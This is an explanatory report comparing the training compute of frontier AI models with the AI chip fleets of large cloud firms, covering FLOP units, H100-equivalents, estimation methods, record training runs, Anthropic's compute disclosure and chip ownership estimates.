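# Training compute of frontier AI models compared with the data-centre capacity of large technology firms

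## What is being compared, and in what units

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this arithmetic on specialised chips, hundreds of thousands of which sit in data centres. The firms that run data centres on the largest scale, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These firms and their tenants run far more chips than are used to train any single model. The other chips serve customers, run experiments or do work unrelated to the best-known models. Comparing one training run with the whole stock of hardware shows how much larger a run could become without more chips being built. The result is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and confusing the units can by itself make it wrong by a factor of two.

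A training run sets a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training happens once for each model. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

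All of this work competes for the same chips, and their allocation has been shifting. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers had begun spending more computation at inference, so that a model works for longer before it answers. According to heise online's summary of the report, *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements also come increasingly from the stages after pretraining. Training compute therefore has to include RL as well as pretraining, but it excludes the experiments before a run and customers' use of the model afterwards.

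### An amount, a speed and a power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. By convention, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, even if the chip performs both in one instruction. Training compute is a total count of FLOP, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of a chip or a fleet of chips. Writers often shorten the count to "FLOPs" and the speed to "FLOPS", which are easy to confuse. Some older papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. Despite its name, it is an amount, like the kilowatt-hour.

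Firms often describe their data centres in gigawatts (billions of watts), which measure electrical power. Converting this to computing capacity requires knowing which chips the data centres use. The H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts, according to its maker, NVIDIA. In its methods page, *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI, whose estimates underlie much of this subject, multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by 1.08 to account for the rest of the facility. On those figures, one gigawatt can power about 730,000 H100s.

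That conversion goes out of date quickly, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of 103,000 and 1.7 million H100s. Each gigawatt was therefore equivalent to about half a million H100s at the first date and about 0.9 million at the second. OpenAI's capacity tripled each year when measured in gigawatts and quadrupled when measured in operations per second.

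### What a fleet could deliver

A speed multiplied by a time gives an amount. The capacity formula adds only a correction for the fact that chips never reach their advertised speed:

C = N × s × u × t

In the formula C = N × s × u × t, C is the computation delivered, in FLOP. N is the number of chips, s the rated speed of one chip in FLOP/s, u the utilisation (the share of the rated speed that a training run achieves) and t the time in seconds. Researchers also use the formula to estimate how much computation a past run used. OpenAI wrote that an early image model, iGPT-L, had taken the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. Epoch AI took the V100's rated speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, assumed a utilisation of 30%, and estimated the total at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

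The 30% utilisation figure was an assumption, as such figures usually are. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives several reasons why chips run below their peak speed. Memory often supplies data more slowly than the processor could use it. Chips working on the same model must wait for results to travel between them over a network. Some of the work also does not divide evenly among processors. Even a single chip is very unlikely to exceed 75% utilisation, and large runs spread over many chips typically achieve 30 to 50%. Google trained its language model LaMDA at 56.5%, a high figure for its time. Across 22 models with usable data, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by a factor of only about 1.1 a year, so holding it fixed adds little error to a forecast.

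Headroom compares what the formula yields for some stated hardware and time with the largest run so far:

headroom = log₁₀(C available ÷ C of the largest run)

The logarithm expresses the ratio in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Take a hypothetical firm with 1 million chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for 10⁷ seconds (a little under four months), the fleet delivers 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest training run to date used 20,000 of these chips at the same utilisation for half as long, it used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio is then 100, so the headroom is 2 orders of magnitude.

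The comparison depends on how much hardware a company can devote to one training run, and for how long. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a forecast from 2024, assumed that a company could muster between 10% and 40% of the existing supply of chips for one run, and that the run could last between two and nine months. Together, the most generous assumptions allow a run 18 times as large as the most cautious ones, even with the same estimate of how many chips exist. A headroom figure is therefore of little use unless it states the hardware and duration it assumes.

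### The H100-equivalent and its trap

Companies use chips of very different speeds, so a simple count of chips is misleading. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. According to You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e. They found no published 8-bit speed for Huawei's 910C, so they doubled its 16-bit speed.

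A computer that stores each number in 8 bits (binary digits) keeps fewer significant figures than one that uses 16, but the less precise numbers take up less memory and are quicker to multiply. On the H100, the 8-bit format halves storage and doubles throughput compared with 16-bit (NVIDIA, 2022). An H100e therefore provides 1,979 trillion operations per second to a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic, and about half that to one who trains in 16-bit.

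NVIDIA's specification sheet makes the slip easier. It lists 1,979 trillion operations per second beside the 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion beside the 8-bit ones, each with an asterisk. The asterisk stands for "with sparsity", as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes, and without sparsity the speeds are half as high. Sparsity is a mode that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in a model's parameters, and Epoch AI regards it as relevant only to inference. The same number thus appears twice, with two meanings:

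| Rated speed of one H100, in trillions of operations per second | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 | 3,958 |

Nobody outside the developers knows for certain which row applies to the largest models. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI could identify the number format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many high-profile recent models were among those it could not identify. In that sample, 16-bit was the norm and 8-bit was just emerging, perhaps to become standard by around 2028. Yet Epoch AI justifies the H100e by saying that the major laboratories already use 8-bit formats widely for training, and its November 2026 overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, describes the common formats as 8-bit or 4-bit. These statements are compatible if the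 richest developers moved first, and Epoch AI did find that early adopters of a new format tend to be near the frontier. Even so, 16-bit is a safer assumption for older runs.

Switching to 8-bit arithmetic also does not double the speed of a whole training run. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that a switch late in pretraining increased the text processed per second by about 26%. After 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), the model's errors had grown enough that its developers returned to 16-bit, though they later achieved stable 8-bit training with a modified architecture. *LLMQ* (2025), a training program mainly for consumer graphics cards, ran about 50% faster in 8-bit on sufficiently large models. It fell short of double speed partly because some of its computation stayed in 16-bit. Neither project had a frontier laboratory's dedicated engineers, so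 frontier training runs may gain more.

A training run that achieves 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed achieves only 20% of the 8-bit speed on which the H100e is based. If 8-bit arithmetic makes the run 26% faster, that figure rises to 25%, and if it makes the run 50% faster, to 30%. Multiplying a fleet's capacity in H100e by the customary 40% therefore assumes that training gets the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic. At worst, this doubles the apparent capacity and adds 0.3 orders of magnitude to the headroom. That error is small compared with a gap of two orders of magnitude, but it matters more when estimating when the gap will close, because a developer whose computing power quadruples each year doubles it in six months.

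Datasets also differ in their units. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the performance of leading machines in 16-bit FLOP/s, so its totals must be converted before they can be compared with a fleet measured in H100e. The H100e measures only arithmetic, so it is a tolerable yardstick for training but a poorer one for inference, which competes with training for capacity and depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the year's growth in capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) at 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing capacity.

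### Where a larger run could come from

The invented firm's hundredfold headroom is the product of two factors. Moving the other 980,000 chips from their present work to training would make the run 50 times as large, and training for 10⁷ seconds instead of half that would double it. To enlarge the run further, the firm would have to add chips. With a fleet of 3 million, the largest possible run would be 300 times the existing one, and the headroom would rise from 2 to about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

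A firm can add compute to a training run fastest by moving chips from other work, but only until all its chips are in use on the run. The limit on longer runs is less strict. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake one who started earlier and is still training. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. Building new data centres has no such limit, but it is slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large data centre typically takes one to two years to build.

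Forecasters care about the difference because growth from the first two sources must eventually stop, but from outside it looks the same as growth that could continue. The size of the largest run equals the fleet's speed times the share of the fleet in the run times the duration, adjusted for utilisation. Its yearly growth factor is the product of the growth factors of each. Suppose the invented firm's runs quadruple every year while its fleet only doubles, with the duration fixed. The share must then double every year, and starting from 2% it would pass 100% in under six years, after which the runs can grow only as fast as the fleet, doubling each year.

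The same reasoning applies to a developer's share of all the world's chips. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection to December 2027, the leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if two leading developers hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. Training runs could reach the limit of their share of a single developer's chips sooner. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, which used spending figures from mid-2025, estimated that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger fraction of each laboratory's chips, even if the stock of chips grew more slowly.

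A rising share of the world's chips seems to have contributed little to the growth in training compute up to about 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a frontier run rose 1.69-fold a year and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, for a combined growth of about 2.4-fold. The world's stock of computing power from NVIDIA chips grew almost as fast, at 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Training compute outpaced the hardware mainly because runs lengthened by a factor of about 1.5 a year. On that evidence, growth would first be slowed by the nine-month limit on run length, which Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. A developer who wanted to keep up the old pace after that would have to take a larger share of the chips or build faster.

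## How much computation the largest training runs use

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their largest models, so most of the figures used here are outsiders' estimates. As of December 2026, the highest is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The errors in these estimates range from a few per cent to a factor of five, depending on what information is available. Some developers disclose a model's size and how much text it was trained on. Others disclose the chips they used or the rough cost. For the rest, estimators have little except the model's test scores.

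### Four ways to estimate a run

If the size of the model and the amount of text are public, anyone can count the arithmetic:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. N includes only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

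Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure, labelled "high-precision", in its mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

When the inputs are published, the formula is usually off by only a few per cent, mainly because it leaves out the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another. Leaving out RL is more serious. A model in RL generates attempts, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, before it learns from them, and a count of pretraining tokens includes none of this. Guessed inputs are worse still. Developers tend to increase the data along with the parameters, so estimators often assume a fixed number of tokens per parameter, r. For a model with N parameters, the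 formula then becomes 6 × r × N², so a guess for N that is wrong by a factor of two makes the result wrong by a factor of four.

OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100 has a rated 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, at a utilisation of 33%, the capacity formula gives 25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × 8.2 × 10⁶ = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Ninety days at 30% would give 1.8 × 10²⁵, and 100 days at 50% would give 3.4 × 10²⁵, so the error is less than a factor of two if the account of the hardware is right. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so there is no doubt about the number format. For a run on H100s or newer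 chips, not knowing the format can add another factor of two to the error.

Estimating compute from cost requires converting dollars to chip-hours first. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted by Willison, 2025, a programmer who blogs about language models). Suppose the cost was $30 million and an hour on an H100 cost $2. Anthropic would then have paid for 15 million chip-hours, or 5.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds, and at 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed the run would have used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But "a few tens of millions" could as easily mean $20 million as $90 million, Anthropic may have paid more or less than $2 an hour, and using 8-bit arithmetic would have yielded more FLOP for the same money. Epoch AI lists the run at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range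 of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, or about a factor of three either way.

When a developer gives no usable information, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute it knows. It uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models get higher scores from the same compute, so the curve uses only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models of known compute and estimated their compute from the others. For the largest Llama 3 model it got 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese developer, it got 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. On average the estimates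 were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.

Benchmark scores no longer help to estimate training compute for the models of most interest. Epoch AI does not use them for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which RL has trained to work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 support this caution. They include a general index of capability and each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text before RL begins. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the release, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 has the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902). An estimate based on a curve fitted to older models would have been that o3 had the larger pretraining run.

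The remaining estimates are guesses based on a developer's usual practices and resources. Epoch AI gave no number for o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judged that each had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP because the developers had the hardware for it. It listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, labelled "speculative", reasoning that Opus 4 was larger than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic had almost certainly trained it on a larger scale.

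### The record since GPT-4

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The training run for its successor, Grok 4, then became the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. As of 2 December 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest training compute estimate of any model in Our World in Data's chart of Epoch AI's database.

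| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute, in FLOP | Multiple of the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 |

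Statements by OpenAI and NVIDIA about the hardware allow a rough check on the last figure. OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The chips were from NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That article refers in one place to 100,000 "server racks", which would mean more than seven million chips, because each of these racks holds 72. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as referring to 100,000 GPUs, meaning individual chips.

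Each of these chips has a rated 16-bit speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them deliver 10²⁰ FLOP/s and would take 109 days to reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 54 days if 8-bit arithmetic doubled their speed. Both are ordinary lengths for a training run, so the estimate is plausible. However, the same hardware could also produce quite different totals, from about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months at 16-bit speed to about 2 × 10²⁷ in four months at the full 8-bit speed. A factor of two in either direction (0.3 orders of magnitude) is a fair allowance for this uncertainty.

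### Whether growth has slowed

Published growth rates for training compute differ a little because they cover different sets of models. Our World in Data reports growth of 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010. Epoch AI reports about 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

The record kept up with the faster of these rates until early 2025, rising 22-fold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or 5-fold a year. It then only doubled in the 19 months from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra, or 1.6-fold a year. If the record had grown 4- to 5-fold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, about three times the estimate for Astra.

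OpenAI's models show a similar lag. Before GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the previous one, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to stay on the earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that figure one generation later, but its total also includes training after pretraining.

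Errors in the estimates are probably not large enough to explain the shortfall. If Astra took twice as much computation as estimated, the record still grew only 3.1-fold a year after Grok 4. Astra could have been on trend, at 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this would have required unusually favourable conditions. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 of its chips would have had to run for 290 days at 40% utilisation, longer than the nine months after which Epoch AI considers a run uneconomic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the run would have taken 145 days, but only with a full doubling of speed, which the published experiments with 8-bit training did not achieve. Using many more chips would also have shortened the run, and OpenAI did say "more than" 100,000.

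Fourteen months of slow growth between two clusters is weak evidence of a lasting change in the trend, because the record for training compute moves in jumps that depend heavily on when somebody finishes a new cluster of chips. Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record for 14 months, and then Grok 3 raised it ninefold. Astra arrived 14 months after Grok 4 and raised it less than twofold. The largest training clusters had already reached about 100,000 H100s in 2024, and Astra's chips were about 2.5 times as fast but, judging by OpenAI's statement, not much more numerous. A twofold rise is about what one would expect from that hardware. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 chips are to come online for whatever follows Astra, PC Gamer reported.

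About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, according to Our World in Data. Coverage of 2023 was also incomplete, with figures for 44 of that year's 70 notable base models (those with a pretraining run of their own). But the leading models of 2023, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had estimates, while many of the models now missing are the newest leading ones. If the available estimates are accurate, the largest of them could be lower than the true maximum but not higher.

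Missing data can explain the whole slowdown only if some developer completed a run about three times the size of Astra that no one outside the company could estimate. If Astra was OpenAI's largest run, OpenAI is ruled out until September 2026. Google is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list already had no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the December 2026 data contain no estimate above Astra's for any model, including Gemini 4 and xAI's Grok 5. The lack of a higher estimate is weak evidence of how large a Google run was.

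The record also omits unreleased models. According to 机器之心, by November 2026 OpenAI had an internal model with a lower loss than its best public one, and Anthropic had three internal models dating from August to November. Developers have always trained models some time before releasing them, so the record is too low at every date. The delay would make growth look slower only if it had become longer.

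Pretraining loss is an ambiguous guide to the missing compute figures, because more training compute lowers it, but so do better methods and better data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, measured on text from the company's own code. It finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This suggests that OpenAI's pretraining has not stalled, but part of the contrast comes from how little the loss fell in the earlier period. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, so OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from training after pretraining. The acceleration is therefore compatible with either a large or a modest increase in OpenAI's pretraining compute.

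OpenAI's stated hardware and the estimate for Astra both suggest that growth in its training compute has slowed. Whether growth has slowed across the industry remains unclear while nobody outside Google can estimate how much compute Google's largest runs use.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's training compute was another large gap in the data until 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added on X that people often overestimate the compute behind them. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as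 backslashN (2026) notes in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms.

Only Anthropic knows the true figures, so its statement carries more weight than any outside estimate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for their strictest duties, and Anthropic had argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. If leading models stay under 10²⁶, that is a good argument for the change. This may explain why Anthropic gave a ceiling of exactly 10²⁶, but it is no reason to doubt the statement.

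Outside estimates had been higher. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Opus ranks above Haiku and Sonnet in Anthropic's range and below Mythos and Fable. Nesov estimated that the Opus models have about 650 billion active parameters, based partly on their prices and Anthropic's probable profit margin, and assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter. The first method then gives 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10¹¹)² = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

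A day after the disclosure, Nesov revised these inputs in a reply to backslashN. He lowered the active parameters to about 450 billion and the tokens per parameter to 60, which gives 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10¹¹)² = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the earlier figure. He now also assumed that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, which halves the chips' speed. A quarter of the FLOP at half the speed requires half as many chips for the same training time, so his estimate fell from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

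Nesov's new reconstruction is reasonable, but it is not independent evidence for Anthropic's statement, because he chose the inputs to fit it. It is more useful for showing how uncertain such reconstructions are. He changed the model size, the amount of data, the number format and the utilisation when serving customers, all within plausible limits, and the total fell by a factor of four. Anthropic's statement does not cover Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ and a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Still, if most of its successors took less than 10²⁶, the lower part of that range now looks more likely.

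The highest of the well-known guesses, around 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, is harder to assess. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated in *My picture of the present in AI* that the training run was about this large, judging by Anthropic's total supply of compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the jump in capabilities that came with Mythos Preview in April 2026, quotes the figure and notes that Epoch AI's long-run trend would predict roughly the same amount. Both arguments assume that a leading developer's largest run keeps pace with either its hardware or the historical trend. The disclosure shows that this assumption is false for most Claude models.

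It may still hold for Mythos, because Anthropic said "most". Nesov thinks the statement allows for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that level. "Most" also refers to the number of models, so a small one such as Haiku 5.5 counts as much as Fable 5.2. It is more informative that, according to the statement, some of the models under the ceiling had pushed the frontier. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, two months before Mythos Preview, is a likely example. The statement doesn't cover the three internal models, because Anthropic has not released them.

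The published losses do not show which models went over. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both have a loss of 0.250, which suggests that they share a pretraining run or had very similar ones. Opus 5.5, from a smaller tier, has a loss of 0.243, lower than the 0.248 of Fable 5.1, so size and compute cannot be the only things that lower the loss. Nesov attributes the result to new training methods that achieve what would previously have taken about three times the compute.

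For Mythos and Fable his working assumption is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of Greenblatt's figure. At 60 tokens per parameter, that implies a model with about 900 billion active parameters, twice as many as his revised Opus. Greenblatt's 10²⁷ FLOP implies about 1.7 trillion, nearly four times as many as the revised Opus. If the leaked information mentioned in *Over eight months of progress in two* is right, Anthropic made Mythos larger than Opus. Doubling the size seems easier than quadrupling it, but nothing Anthropic has published rules out 10²⁷ FLOP.

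The total for a single run may also understate the computation behind a model. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total then excludes the computation used to train the larger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model was used in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 2026, however, Nesov thinks that Anthropic may have partly trained Opus 4.8 by distilling Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could accurately be counted as a run of less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even though Anthropic could not have made it without a larger run.

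The comparison with data-centre capacity depends more on which training run is chosen than on the error in any one estimate. GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the right figure for estimating how far the largest known run could grow. A typical Claude model of 2026 took less than about a ninth of that, so the same fleet's headroom is at least about nine times as large when measured against such a model. Anyone calculating Anthropic's own headroom therefore has to state whether they start from an Opus model or from Mythos.

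## How much AI hardware the large firms own, and how much of it model developers use

At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. The five model developers with the most capacity, including Google's and Meta's laboratories, probably used less than half of the capacity then running. Epoch AI estimated these figures from manufacturers' chip sales. It worked out who had bought the chips, subtracted those not yet installed, and estimated how much of each owner's fleet the developers used. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Company accounts support the sales figures, but Epoch AI relied largely on judgement to divide Google's fleet between its AI laboratory and its other businesses.

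### Chips sold

Manufacturers rarely publish how many AI chips they ship, but most publish their revenue. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from revenue, reported prices and analysts' estimates of volumes. It estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts NVIDIA's share at over 13 million, or about two-thirds. Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) made up another 3.7 million. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are based on Amazon's statements, and those for Huawei on third-party estimates.

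The total covers data-centre chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because both firms make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. It also leaves out unsold chips in manufacturers' warehouses.

The fleet figures also exclude ordinary servers, which hyperscalers run in huge numbers for websites, databases and storage. Their central processing units (CPUs) are good at carrying out varied instructions one after another, whereas an AI chip performs the same multiplication and addition on thousands of numbers at once. A server CPU with 64 cores, each performing 64 operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second, reaches about 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 1% of an H100's 16-bit speed. Some recent CPUs have additional circuits that raise this tenfold or more, but they still lack the fast memory and chip-to-chip links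 that a large training run needs. Including CPU servers would therefore increase the fleet totals but not the size of the largest possible training run. A hyperscaler's total electricity use is a poor guide to its AI capacity because it includes the power these servers use.

### Who owns them

Google designs its TPUs for its own data centres, so Epoch AI assigns all of them to Google. It likewise assigns all Trainium chips to Amazon. NVIDIA's customers are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with NVIDIA's statement to investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half between companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of NVIDIA's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 NVIDIA AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000.

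Epoch AI checks these shares against capital expenditure (capex), the firms' spending on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets. If Meta had bought a constant 11% of NVIDIA's data-centre products, those purchases would have shrunk as a share of its capex in 2025, while Meta was expanding its AI programme. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

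Most of the analysts' figures describe 2024 or earlier, which weakens Epoch AI's estimate because NVIDIA shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI therefore divided most of the stock between owners using older shares, which it adjusted to agree with NVIDIA's newer statements and the firms' capex. A target that Meta announced in January 2024 gives the result some outside support. Meta aimed to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, and Epoch AI's median estimate of Meta's NVIDIA chips at that date is 603,000, but Meta never confirmed that it had reached the target.

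Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Together, the five had about 14.3 million. Epoch AI reports that their share of the world total rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

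Chinese companies collectively owned just over 5% of the world total. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggled chips are probably counted in the world total under another owner, because NVIDIA would have recorded the original sale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Even several times that number would hardly change the ranking of firms that own millions of chips.

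Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a company as owning the chips it controls, even if outside investors own part of the data centre. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, so OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips in these data, despite being among the largest users.

### From delivery to operation

A chip that NVIDIA has sold may not yet be running. NVIDIA records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre, where technicians install and connect them. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to the first income from the hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating in racks of NVIDIA's new GB200 chips delayed many installations across the industry for months.

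Estimates of how much AI hardware is running depend heavily on how long installation takes, because the stock is growing quickly. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so chips delivered in the last three months of the year made up between a fifth and a quarter of all AI chips ever sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

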